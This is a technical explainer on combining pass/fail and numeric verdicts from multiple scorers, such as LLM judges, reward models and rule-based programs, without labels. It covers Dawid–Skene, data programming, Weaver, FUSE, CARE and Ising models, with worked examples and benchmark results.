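The keyword check and the LLM judge from the earlier examples have very different sensitivities and specificities, so the formula above doesn't suit them. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger solved the general case for pass/fail scorers in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014). Their method uses each scorer's average verdict, the covariance of each pair of scorers, and a third-order moment for each group of three. The covariance is the average product of two scorers' deviations from their own average verdicts, and the third-order moment is the average product of three scorers' deviations.

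Suppose 20% of outputs are good, and a second program with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7 joins the check and the judge.

| | Keyword check | LLM judge | Second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (to be estimated) | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity (to be estimated) | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Observed pass rate | 12.6% | 42% | 38% |
| Average verdict | −0.748 | −0.16 | −0.24 |

The observed covariances are 0.2035 between the check and the judge, 0.1357 between the check and the program, and 0.1536 between the judge and the program. The third-order moment is 0.0977.

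The calculation starts with the covariances. If *p* is the share of good outputs, each covariance is the product of two numbers, one per scorer, of the form

*v* = 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The square-root formula therefore works on covariances too, and it gives *v* = 0.424 for the check, 0.48 for the judge and 0.32 for the program.

The third-order moment then gives the share of good outputs, *p*. Dividing this moment by the product of the three *v*'s gives 0.0977 / 0.0651 = 1.5, which must equal (1 − 2*p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), so *p* = 0.2. This works because rare good outputs skew the verdicts by producing occasional joint passes far from the average. When exactly half of the outputs are good, the third-order moment is zero.

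Finally, the average verdicts separate sensitivity from specificity:

sensitivity = ½(1 + average verdict + *v*√((1 − *p*)/*p*)),

specificity = ½(1 − average verdict + *v*√(*p*/(1 − *p*))).

For the keyword check, the sensitivity is ½(1 − 0.748 + 0.848) = 0.55 and the specificity is ½(1 + 0.748 + 0.212) = 0.98, both as expected.

The method assumes that the outputs are an independent random sample, that the errors of any three scorers are conditionally independent, and that more than half of the scorers do better than chance. Under these assumptions, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* outputs. If the share of good outputs is known, the method doesn't need the third-order moment, and independence between pairs of scorers is enough.

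Jaffe and colleagues tested the method on five real datasets. One contained about 19,000 telescope recordings. They trained ten classifiers on it, each on a separate random sample of 200 recordings, and repeated this 30 times. Votes weighted by the estimated error rates were clearly more accurate than majority votes, and about two points more accurate than an older method that doesn't treat sensitivity and specificity separately. Training on separate samples probably made the classifiers' errors more independent than those of LLM judges, which learn from much the same text.

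*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses logical constraints between answers, as well as agreement, to estimate accuracy without labels. If a classifier assigns an item to two mutually exclusive categories, at least one assignment is wrong. The estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies on four datasets. An LLM judge with position bias breaks a similar constraint when its preference changes after the answers are swapped, because it can't be right in both orders.

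### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene's method from 1979 reaches the same kind of estimate by repeated guessing. It alternates between two calculations that earlier sections have already described, error tables and the log-odds rule:

1. Guess which outputs are good, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as labels, and calculate the share of good outputs and an error table for each scorer.
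3. Use the log-odds rule with these tables to calculate a new probability that each output is good.
4. Return to step 2 with the probabilities as fractional labels, and stop when the numbers settle.

In step 2, an output that is 70% likely to be good counts as 0.7 of a good output and 0.3 of a bad one. If these probabilities add up to 120 across all outputs and to 90 across the outputs a scorer passes, the scorer's estimated sensitivity is 90/120, or 75%. Statisticians call the procedure *expectation-maximisation* (EM).

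The table shows the first rounds for scorers A, B and C, whose errors are independent. For simplicity, each scorer has a single accuracy, and there are equal numbers of good and bad outputs.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority vote as label) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 83.7% | 63.3% |
| 5 | 86.5% | 82.8% | 60.3% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The first round makes C look more accurate than it is because C's own vote helps decide the majority. Later rounds correct this quickly, but the estimates for A and B need many more rounds to approach their true values.

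EM uses every combination of verdicts rather than only pairs and triples, and it extends easily to more than two categories. It assumes that the scorers are conditionally independent and that each scorer's error rates are the same for every output. The starting guess matters because EM finds a solution that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best overall. Jaffe and colleagues suggest starting from the verdicts their method produces.

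### Data programming

PAJAMA combines its 52 scoring programs with the data-programming model behind Snorkel. For each pair of answers, program *i* casts a vote λᵢ of +1 for the first answer or −1 for the second, and *Y* is the true preference. The model is

Pr(votes given *Y*) = exp(θ₁λ₁*Y* + θ₂λ₂*Y* + …) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. A larger θ means a more reliable program. Because the terms simply add up in the exponent, the votes are conditionally independent, and program *i* is right with probability *e*^θᵢ / (*e*^θᵢ + *e*^−θᵢ). An accuracy of 90% corresponds to θ = 1.10, exactly half of the log-odds weight of 2.20. So once the accuracies are known, the model combines votes in the same way as the log-odds rule with one accuracy per scorer.

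Because *Y* is unobserved, the software searches for the θ values that best fit the votes, allowing for both possible labels. In some versions, users can also list pairs of rules they expect to err together, and the model includes a term for each pair, but this helps only if users know which pairs to list.

Letting programs abstain can also affect results. In the first version of PAJAMA, Huang and colleagues did not let programs abstain, so every tie became a vote for the second answer. When Fu and colleagues replaced abstentions with random votes in their own system, its results fell by 25.6 points.

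They also compared data programming with majority vote on seven labelling tasks. The table gives the F1 scores of models trained on the combined labels.

| Task | Majority vote | Data programming | FlyingSquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in news text | 19.3 | 44.7 | 49.6 |
| Spam comments | 88.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment about the weather | 87.3 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| Interviews in TV news | 58.0 | 8.7 | 91.9 |
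| Commercials in TV news | 91.8 | 90.5 | 92.3 |
| Tennis rallies | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| Basketball videos | 8.1 | 7.7 | 37.9 |

Data programming scored lower than majority vote on three of the four video tasks, and almost 50 points lower on interviews. It treats each video frame separately, although neighbouring frames are nearly alike. FlyingSquid links neighbouring frames on these tasks, and an older method that also links them scored 92.0 on interviews. Answers to the same question are similarly related, so a model that treats them as unrelated may also go wrong.

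### Beating chance

All these methods have two solutions that fit the data equally well. If A, B and C were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time instead of 90%, 80% and 60%, they would agree with one another just as often. Choosing between the solutions requires an assumption, usually that most scorers are right more often than chance.

The assumption that most scorers beat chance can fail when someone adds many poor rules. Suppose two good scorers are each right 80% of the time, and three programs that reward length are each right 40% of the time because short answers tend to be better on the task. Even if all the errors are independent, a method that relies on the assumption will choose the solution in which the three programs are right 60% of the time and the two good scorers only 20%, so it will reverse the good scorers' verdicts.

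Beating chance means passing a larger share of the good outputs than of the bad ones, so that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, call the difference between these two shares the *acceptance gap*. A judge can beat chance without being right more than half the time on both good and bad outputs. Their smallest judge, with one billion parameters, accepted 88% of right answers and 79% of wrong ones on one test, so it narrowly met the condition.

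Zhang and Martinez prove that their model does not need this assumption when the true labels of a suitably chosen subset are known, for example from human labelling. Knowing that one scorer beats chance is also enough to choose between the two solutions.

Rules with accuracy close to chance are harmless when that accuracy is known, but they add noise when it has to be estimated. Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimation error that grows with the fifth power of 1/*a*, where *a* measures how far the weakest scorer's accuracy is above chance. If that accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, *a* halves and the limit rises 32-fold, and it would take about 1,000 times as many outputs to bring the limit back down. The actual error may be far smaller than the limit, but dropping very weak rules is still sensible.

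Near-copies of a poor rule distort the estimates more than unrelated poor rules do. Suppose scorer A is right 90% of the time and two identical programs are each right 60% of the time. The programs always agree, so their average product is 1, and each has an average product of 0.16 with A. The square-root formula then gives the two programs an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 58%. Huang and colleagues found that programs written by a language model often reuse the same criteria with small variations, so they asked for programs on six different criteria. This seems to have helped, since accuracy kept rising as they added programs.

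### Repeated verdicts from one judge

Running the same LLM judge several times may be an easy way to get enough verdicts for these methods. Zhang and Martinez tested this with seven open models, which judged 250 answers ten times each under three prompts. People had already labelled whether each answer matched the reference.

The ten verdicts were far from independent. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the formula for correlated judges, ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

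A standard model that assumed independence underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted never contained the value calculated from human labels. This happened because, when a judge passes the same wrong answer all ten times, the model treats the answer as almost certainly right and counts the ten mistakes as correct verdicts.

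Zhang and Martinez fixed the model by letting each answer have its own chance of passing and adding a parameter for how much these chances vary. On the balanced data, the 95% intervals then contained the true value about 90% of the time. The extra parameter requires at least five verdicts per answer instead of three, and the change didn't help much when the judge was weak. How well the model recovered the true labels depended almost entirely on the acceptance gap. When the gap was small, adding human labels improved the estimated share of right answers but not the verdicts on individual answers.

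### Weaver

Weaver is the method that Saad-Falcon and colleagues developed to combine their 33 LLM judges and reward models. A language model writes 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picks the one most likely to be correct. Each judge or reward model, which they call a *verifier*, has its own sensitivity and specificity, and the verifiers are conditionally independent. For two verifiers, the model implies that

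share of answers both pass = *p* × sens₁ × sens₂ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − spec₁)(1 − spec₂).

Weaver writes similar equations for the other combinations of verdicts and for each verifier's pass rate. It then searches for the sensitivities and specificities that come closest to satisfying all the equations. It gets *p* from a small labelled sample, so it does not need third-order moments.

Before fitting the model, Weaver rescales the scores, converts them to passes and fails, and removes verifiers that pass too many or too few answers. If between 20% and 80% of answers are correct, it drops verifiers that pass less than 20% or more than 80% of them. If fewer than 20% are correct, it drops only verifiers that pass more than 80%, and if more than 80% are correct, it drops only those that pass less than 20%. Filtering raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 79.4% to 85.2%. Nearly all of this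 gain came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%.

Weaver still needs labels for about 1% of the questions, typically five to ten, to estimate *p* and set the cutoffs between pass and fail. In one test, labelling 1% of the questions gave an average accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 79.0% for a fixed cutoff of 0.5. Labelling 5% raised accuracy to 87.5%, and further labels did not improve it. The researchers also used labelled training data to exclude reward models that ranked answers no better than chance, so the better-than-chance condition was partly met in advance.

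Using unlabelled answers this way helps a lot when there are very few labels. The table compares Weaver with logistic regression when both have labels for 1% of the questions. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers.

| | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70.5% | 55.9% | 72.1% |
| Weaver | 90.4% | 67.1% | 87.0% |

On MATH500, logistic regression did worse than simply taking the model's first answer, which was correct 78.0% of the time.

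In the main results, Weaver picked a correct answer for 93.4% of questions on MATH500, 94.9% on college-level MMLU and 90.2% on MMLU Pro. The published figure for GPQA Diamond is 72.1%, but Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) give 64.1% in *FUSE*, because they found typing errors in the published tables when they ran the code.

The independence assumption fails partly because questions vary in difficulty, and a hard one makes many verifiers err at once. Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group of questions of similar difficulty. With tuned cutoffs, this raised average accuracy by 4.8 points for answers from a small Llama model and by one point for the larger one. However, they sorted the questions by difficulty using the correct answers, which a team without labels wouldn't have, so the gain only shows what is possible.

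### FUSE

FUSE also combines verifiers to pick the best of many answers, but it uses no labels. It is based on a method by Jaffe and colleagues. When Lee and colleagues tried that method unchanged on Weaver's data, it picked fewer correct answers than a plain average of the verifiers' scores in 7 of 10 settings. This was probably because many of the reward models' scores were strongly correlated, even among answers that were all correct or all wrong.

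FUSE therefore starts by testing for dependence. Under the assumptions of the moment method, the third-order moment of three scorers divided by the covariance of two of them depends only on the remaining scorer, so each scorer's ratio should be the same whichever pair is used with it.

Suppose a fourth scorer with *v* = 0.4 joins the keyword check, the LLM judge and the second program. With 20% good outputs, its ratio should be 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 for every pair of the other three. If a shared bias raises the covariance of the check and the judge by a quarter but does not change the third-order moments, the ratio for that pair falls to 0.48 while the other two stay at 0.6. FUSE measures how much each scorer's ratios vary and adds up the results. This requires at least four scorers, because with three, each scorer has only one ratio and there is nothing to compare it with.

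A large total proves that the scorers are dependent, but dependent scorers can also produce a small one. If half of the outputs are good and a bias affects good and bad outputs equally, the third-order moments are all zero and the ratios cannot differ. The test also can't distinguish quality from another property. Several programs that detect long answers with independent errors would pass it perfectly, and the method would estimate how well they detect length.

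FUSE uses the test to choose how to transform the scores. By default, it turns each verifier's scores into passes and fails, searching for the set of cutoffs that minimizes the total. It then estimates each verifier's sensitivity and specificity with the moment method and drops verifiers that appear to be worse than chance.

In the last step, FUSE calculates the probability that an answer is correct from each group of three verifiers and averages the results, which avoids assuming that all the verifiers are independent of one another. With 33 verifiers, there are 5,456 such groups. Averaging these probabilities is more cautious than multiplying 33 likelihood ratios, which would count shared evidence many times. FUSE then uses the averages as substitute labels to train a logistic regression on the original scores.

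The table gives the share of questions for which each method picked a correct answer from 100 candidates, averaged over GPQA, GPQA Diamond, MATH500, MMLU and MMLU Pro. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, so those two results overlap.

| Method | Questions labelled | Answers from Llama 70B | Answers from Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | None | 63.1% | 43.4% |
| Dawid–Skene | None | 69.5% | 49.1% |
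| Plain average of scores | None | 77.9% | 60.1% |
| FUSE | None | 81.9% | 64.4% |
| Weaver | 5% | 81.8% | 64.3% |
| Logistic regression | 5% | 82.7% | 60.8% |

FUSE beat both the plain average and Dawid–Skene in all ten settings, leading the plain average by 0.4 to 8.7 points. FUSE and Weaver each won five of their ten comparisons. Their averages were nearly equal, but their results differed widely on answers from the small model, where Weaver led by 6.6 points on GPQA and FUSE led by 9.1 on MATH500.

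FUSE can fit its model separately to the answers for each question, which helps when the questions are varied. On a mixture of all five benchmarks, it picked a correct answer 81.8% of the time for the large Llama model, compared with 79.4% for an equally weighted average of the verifiers and 78.3% for Weaver, which fits one model to all questions.

On harder questions, the gains were small. Lee and colleagues took 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam for which Gemini 3 Pro had written at least one correct answer in 50 attempts. A single attempt was correct 52.1% of the time. FUSE reached 54.3%. Weaver reached 51.2% and the plain average 51.4%, both slightly worse than no selection. The best of the seven verifiers reached 53.5% alone, about five questions fewer than FUSE, but identifying it required labels.

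On 123 problems adapted from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, FUSE and the plain average tied at 63.8%, ahead of Weaver at 62.1%. The nine verifiers were about equally accurate and nearly independent, so equal weights were close to the best possible. Unequal weights can help more when rule-based scorers are combined with LLM judges, because their accuracies differ more. Neither study tested such a mixture; all of their verifiers were language models or reward models.

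## Modelling the biases that scorers share

A program that only counts words can correct LLM judges that favour long answers. A small model shows how much it can help.

Suppose quality *Q* and length *C* are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. An LLM judge's score is *Q* + *C* + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.25. A length counter's score is *C* + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.1. The counter has noise because the judge's score may depend on something that a word count measures imperfectly, such as the number of paragraphs.

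| Score | Share of quality's variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Length counter alone | 1.00 |
| Plain average of the two | 0.81 |
| Judge alone | 0.56 |
| 0.75 × judge − 0.68 × counter | 0.25 |

The unexplained share is one minus the squared correlation with quality, so rescaling a score doesn't change it. The last row is the best linear combination. The judge's score has a variance of 2.25, the counter's has a variance of 1.1, and their covariance is 1. The judge's covariance with quality is 1 and the counter's is 0, so the best weights *a* and *b* solve

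2.25*a* + *b* = 1 and *a* + 1.1*b* = 0.

Most of the length then cancels, because 0.75*C* − 0.68*C* is only 0.07*C*. The plain average adds the counter instead of subtracting it, which doubles the influence of length.

These weights still work if longer answers merely tend to be better. With the same judge and a correlation of 0.5 between length and quality, they leave 0.24 unexplained, compared with 0.22 for the best possible weights. But they fail if length is part of what makes an answer good. Suppose readers want detail, so that true quality is *Q* + *C*. The judge alone then leaves only 0.11 unexplained, while the score corrected for length leaves 0.56.

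The two scorers produce the same scores whether quality is *Q* or *Q* + *C*, so no analysis of the scores alone can show which weights are right. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) similarly proves that when quality and a confounder of equal strength affect a panel in different patterns, infinitely many other pairs of patterns would produce the same distribution of scores. A method without labels therefore has to assume something about which shared influence is quality.

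### How much LLM judges' errors overlap

The nine judges that Kohli tested were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, according to the formula for correlated judges. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness barely changed this figure, leaving it between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. By the same formula, ten people labelling items from Kohli's three datasets would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

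Item difficulty explains little of this. If it were the only thing linking the judges' errors, the panel should have been right about 94% of the time on the main dataset, but it was right only 72% of the time. Difficulty accounted for 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from fully independent judges, depending on how finely Kohli grouped the items.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

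Errors are even more strongly correlated across repeated runs of one judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Combining five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Stronger judges were less biased towards padded answers, with a measure of this bias falling from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

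Ignoring the overlap can change the result of an evaluation. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between two systems was significant under a test that counted every vote as separate evidence but not under one that counted each item once.

The average correlation between scorers' errors can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues distinguish errors that most judges share from errors concentrated in a smaller group. When errors are concentrated, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. An aggregation model therefore needs to represent which scorers err together, as well as the average correlation.

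### How CARE estimates shared influences

CARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, is designed to estimate both quality and the confounders from the scores. Its version for numeric scores, CARE-SVD, assumes that the scores and the hidden factors behind them follow a joint normal distribution.

This example applies the steps to six scorers. Four LLM judges each return *Q* + 0.5*C* + noise, and two length programs each return *C* + noise. *Q* and *C* are again unrelated, each with a variance of 1. Each scorer's noise also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to *Q*, *C* and the other scorers' noise.

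**Inverting the covariances.** CARE first calculates the covariance matrix of the scores and inverts it. In the inverse, the entry for two scorers describes how they are related once the other scorers are taken into account. If the entry is zero, neither score helps predict the other when all the rest are known.

**Splitting the inverse.** The inverse equals *S* − *L*. The matrix *S* holds direct links between particular scorers, such as two programs that share code. If few scorers have such links, *S* is *sparse*, meaning that most of its entries are zero. The matrix *L* holds the effect of the hidden factors. It has *low rank*, meaning that it can be built from a few patterns across the scorers, at most one per factor.

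| Entry | Covariance | Inverse | *S* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with itself | 2.25 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Program with itself | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Two judges | 1.25 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Two programs | 1.00 | −0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Judge and program | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

In real data only the first two columns are available. CARE searches for the *S* and *L* that minimise

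½‖inverse − (*S* − *L*)‖² + γ(‖*S*‖₁ + τ‖*L*‖\*).

The first term measures how badly the split fits. ‖*S*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of *S*, and penalising it pushes small links to zero. ‖*L*‖\* is the sum of the strengths of the patterns in *L*, and penalising it keeps the number of patterns low. The settings γ and τ control the two penalties.

**Extracting the factors.** CARE then breaks *L* into perpendicular directions, each representing one factor. Each factor has a strength and a list of *loadings*, which describe how strongly each scorer responds to it.

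| Direction | Strength | Loading of each judge | Loading of each program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Second | 0.59 | −0.18 | 0.66 |

**Choosing the quality factor.** By default, CARE treats the strongest factor as quality. It assumes that quality affects nearly all competent scorers, while a bias has a weaker effect or affects only some of them. If this is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest either picking the factor that best matches a small set of human ratings or preferring a factor with similar loadings on many scorers over one that a few scorers dominate.

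**Setting the weights.** The method uses the loadings of the chosen direction as the scorers' weights. In the example, each length program gets a weight of 0.26, although it measures only length. This error arises because the method assumes that the true patterns of quality and length are perpendicular. If no scorer responds negatively to either, the patterns can be perpendicular only when no scorer responds to both, but all four judges respond to both.

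Zhao and colleagues offer a rule for such cases, which subtracts the other directions in proportion to their strength:

weights = λ\***u**\* − (λ₂**u**₂ + λ₃**u**₃ + …),

where λ\* and **u**\* are the strength and loadings of the quality direction, and the other terms belong to the confounders. In the example, this makes the programs' weights negative.

| Method | Weight of each judge | Weight of each program | Unexplained share |
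|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Strongest direction | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Average of the judges only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Subtraction rule | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.27 |
| Best possible | 0.19 | −0.13 | 0.25 |

The rule depends on a choice of sign. Reversing the signs of the second direction would describe the same factor equally well, but the rule would then add length and leave 0.77 unexplained. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, the rule improved the estimates when the factors overlapped and made them slightly worse when they didn't. If the judges have no length bias, subtracting the length programs only adds noise.

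The error in the estimated directions shrinks as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of outputs. It grows as the strengths of two directions get closer, and if the strengths are equal, the data cannot separate the two directions.

Kohli doubts that confounder models can help panels of LLM judges much. The paper cites *From Many Voices to One*, an earlier workshop version of CARE, but does not test its method. The doubt is justified when all scorers respond to quality and the confounder in the same proportion. Without the two length programs, the example has four interchangeable judges, and no weights can separate *Q* from 0.5*C*. Even an unlimited number of such judges would leave 0.20 unexplained. Adding a rule-based scorer that responds mainly to length makes the separation possible.

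### The cost of leaving confounders out

Many aggregation models have a single hidden variable, quality, so they attribute every shared influence to it. Zhao and colleagues put a limit on the resulting error. Let **k**₁ be the list of links between quality and the scorers, **k**₂, **k**₃ and so on the lists for the confounders, and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on the inverse variances of the factors once the scores are known. The strength of quality is δ = ‖**k**₁‖²/*d*₁, and the confounders together contribute the matrix

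*E* = **k**₂**k**₂ᵀ/*d*₂ + **k**₃**k**₃ᵀ/*d*₃ + …

If the size of *E*, written ‖*E*‖, is at most half of δ, then

distance between the estimated and true quality directions ≤ 2‖*E*‖/δ,

where both directions have length 1. The error is therefore largest when the confounders are strong and the quality signal is weak. If the confounders are a fifth as strong as quality, the distance is at most 0.4, an angle of about 23 degrees. If they are half as strong, the limit is 60 degrees, which is too wide to be of much use.

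The actual error can be much smaller, and it is zero when the confounders' patterns are perpendicular to quality's, because the strongest direction is then exactly right. The same limit applies to CARE's default weights, which also come from the strongest direction. Adding factors to the model corrects an overlap only if the final weights use them, as the subtraction rule does.

### Using three scorers at a time

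CARE-SVD relies on how pairs of scores vary together, so it fails when a confounder causes the strongest pattern in the pairs. CARE-Tensor also uses products of three scores, which can separate factors that pairs cannot, much as a third-order moment revealed the share of good outputs in the previous section. These products add no information if the scores jointly follow a single bell curve, so CARE-Tensor assumes that outputs fall into distinct groups.

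With one confounder there are four groups, because an output can be good or bad and the confounder can be present or absent. The method works as follows:

1. Split the inverse covariance as before, and use *S* to divide the scorers into three sets with no strong direct links between them.
2. Average the products of one score from each set over all outputs.
3. Break the resulting three-way table into four components, which gives each group's share of the outputs and its average score from every scorer.
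4. Decide which two groups are good, by default the two that score highest along the strongest direction of *L*.
5. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an output belongs to either good group.

Suppose the four groups are equally common and an LLM judge gives them these average scores, with a standard deviation of 1:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 4 | 6 |
| Good | 6 | 8 |

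A score of 6 could mean a good short answer or a bad long one. The probability that the answer is good is 88% if the other scorers show that it is short, and 12% if they show that it is long.

Zhao and colleagues simulated a case that needs this method. Of 36 scorers, 24 responded only to a confounder, nine only to quality and three to both. As the confounder grew stronger, the accuracy of CARE-SVD and simpler methods fell towards chance, while CARE-Tensor remained accurate. However, they gave CARE-Tensor the correct three sets and used a small labelled sample to identify the good groups. The default choice in step 4 relies on the strongest direction, which was the confounder here, so the method needs labels in the situation where it is most useful.

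The division into sets also matters. In another simulation with 12 scorers, grouping them by their estimated links gave less than a tenth of the error of grouping them at random. The method can also need a lot of data, because the number of outputs required by the theoretical guarantee grows with the sixth power of the noise. Doubling the noise therefore requires 64 times as many outputs.

### Results on twelve datasets

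Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with panels of 11 to 20 open models, each with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On six datasets, the judges gave numeric scores, and error was the average absolute difference from the reference rating. They compared CARE with four simpler methods, which were majority vote, a plain average and two data-programming models.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Best simpler method | CARE-SVD | Reduction against best |
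|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (simplified sentences, 0–100) | 31.15 | 29.07 | 27.63 | 5% |
| FeedbackQA | 0.822 | 0.793 | 0.730 | 8% |
| Review-5K (research papers) | 2.608 | 2.274 | 1.957 | 14% |
| Summaries | 1.417 | 1.362 | 1.325 | 3% |
| UltraFeedback (chatbot answers) | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.623 | 8% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.694 | 25% |

CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six. The paper's headline error reduction of up to 26.8% is relative to majority vote on UltraFeedback, where a plain average was already much better than majority vote.

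Each item in the other six datasets has two possible answers. In five of them, the task is to choose the better or safer of two texts, and in CivilComments it is to decide whether a comment is toxic. The table gives accuracy in percent. The simpler methods include three classical crowdsourcing models, one of which is Dawid–Skene.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Best simpler method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
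|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP (forum answers) | 62.6 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-SVD did worse than majority vote on three of these datasets and only slightly better than chance on SHP. CARE-Tensor beat every simpler method on five and did slightly worse than the best of them on the sixth, so it seems the safer choice for this kind of data.

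These results required some labels. Zhao and colleagues reserved 15% of each dataset to choose γ, and for CARE-Tensor also τ, by comparing the output with the correct answers. A team without labels would have to choose these settings another way and might get worse results.

The gains also don't always come from removing a confounder. Zhao and colleagues found only one sizeable recovered factor each on FeedbackQA and the numeric summaries, so CARE's lower error there probably comes from weighting the judges better. On the other four scoring datasets, the strongest factor gave a lower error than any other factor, which supports choosing it by default.

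Shin and Sala, who also co-wrote CARE, later found cases where it did worse than a plain average. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, CARE-SVD's error was 0.998 and the average's was 0.981. On MT-Bench, where people chose between two answers, the average was right 61.3% of the time, CARE-SVD 59.4% and CARE-Tensor 58.1%.

### Two deliberately biased scorers

These comparisons show whether the combined score improved, but not whether CARE found the biases. Zhao and colleagues tested this directly on FeedbackQA. They started with a panel of ten LLM judges and added the ratings of two people and two programs that respond to length or to particular words. CARE-SVD found two main factors.

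| Scorer | Loading on quality | Loading on length |
|---|---|---|
| Length program | 0.098 | 0.742 |
| Keyword program | 0.035 | 0.290 |
| First person | 0.337 | 0.078 |
| Second person | 0.338 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.804 | 0.016 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.715 | −0.051 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.706 | −0.152 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.243 | 0.595 |

The length program loaded heavily on one factor and very little on the other, as it should. The smallest Gemma model also loaded heavily on length, a bias that nobody had planted.

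The human ratings are less reassuring, because both people had much lower loadings on the quality factor than the best LLM judges. Noise may explain this, since noisy scorers get lower loadings. But the factor may also partly represent what language models agree on and people don't. The results don't show whether it does, because they include the loadings but not the accuracy of the combined score.

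On other datasets, Zhao and colleagues compared the confounders with measurable features of the text. On Review-5K, one confounder correlated with length at 0.49. On the PKU safety data, the closest match was also length, but the correlation was only 0.12, so most of what that confounder represents remains unknown.

They also took an existing set of answers to which GPT-4 had added either emojis and formatting or fake citations, and measured how far these changes moved the combined score. Formatting moved CARE-SVD's score by a mean of 0.38 points and a plain average of the scores by 0.51. Fake citations moved them by 0.23 and 0.33. A method that compresses its scores into a narrower range would also show smaller shifts, so the test is convincing only alongside the accuracy results. They separately tested wrong answers written to fool the judges.

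### Modelling pairs of scorers

*Ising models* describe dependence between particular scorers, without assuming a common cause. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, apply them to pass/fail verdicts. If *J*ⱼ is 1 when scorer *j* passes an output and 0 when it doesn't, the probability of a set of verdicts on outputs with true label *y* is proportional to

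exp( sum of *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ over all scorers + sum of *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ over all pairs ).

Each *h*ⱼ sets how readily scorer *j* passes outputs of that kind. A positive *coupling* *W*ⱼₖ makes joint passes more common, and a negative one makes them rarer. For two scorers, this model is another way to write the joint error table described earlier. For ten scorers, the model needs 55 numbers per label instead of the 1,023 in a full table.

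If the couplings are the same for good and bad outputs, they cancel in the likelihood ratio, and the best rule is a weighted vote. Its weights differ from those of the log-odds rule because they account for the overlap between scorers. If the couplings differ, the rule needs an extra term for each pair of scorers that both pass an output. Agreement can then be evidence in itself, for example if judges nearly always vote together on one kind of output and split on the other.

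Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges, two of which tend to vote alike. For one set of verdicts, the correct probability of a positive label is 4%, but the log-odds rule gives 97%, even when it uses each judge's exact error rates. This set of verdicts occurs on about one output in 400. Over all sets of verdicts, the rule that uses the correct probabilities is right 86.2% of the time and the log-odds rule 83.8%.

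The paper also proves that, in some cases where every judge is better than chance, a rule that assumes independence still makes a fixed share of errors however many judges vote, while the best rule's error falls to zero as judges are added.

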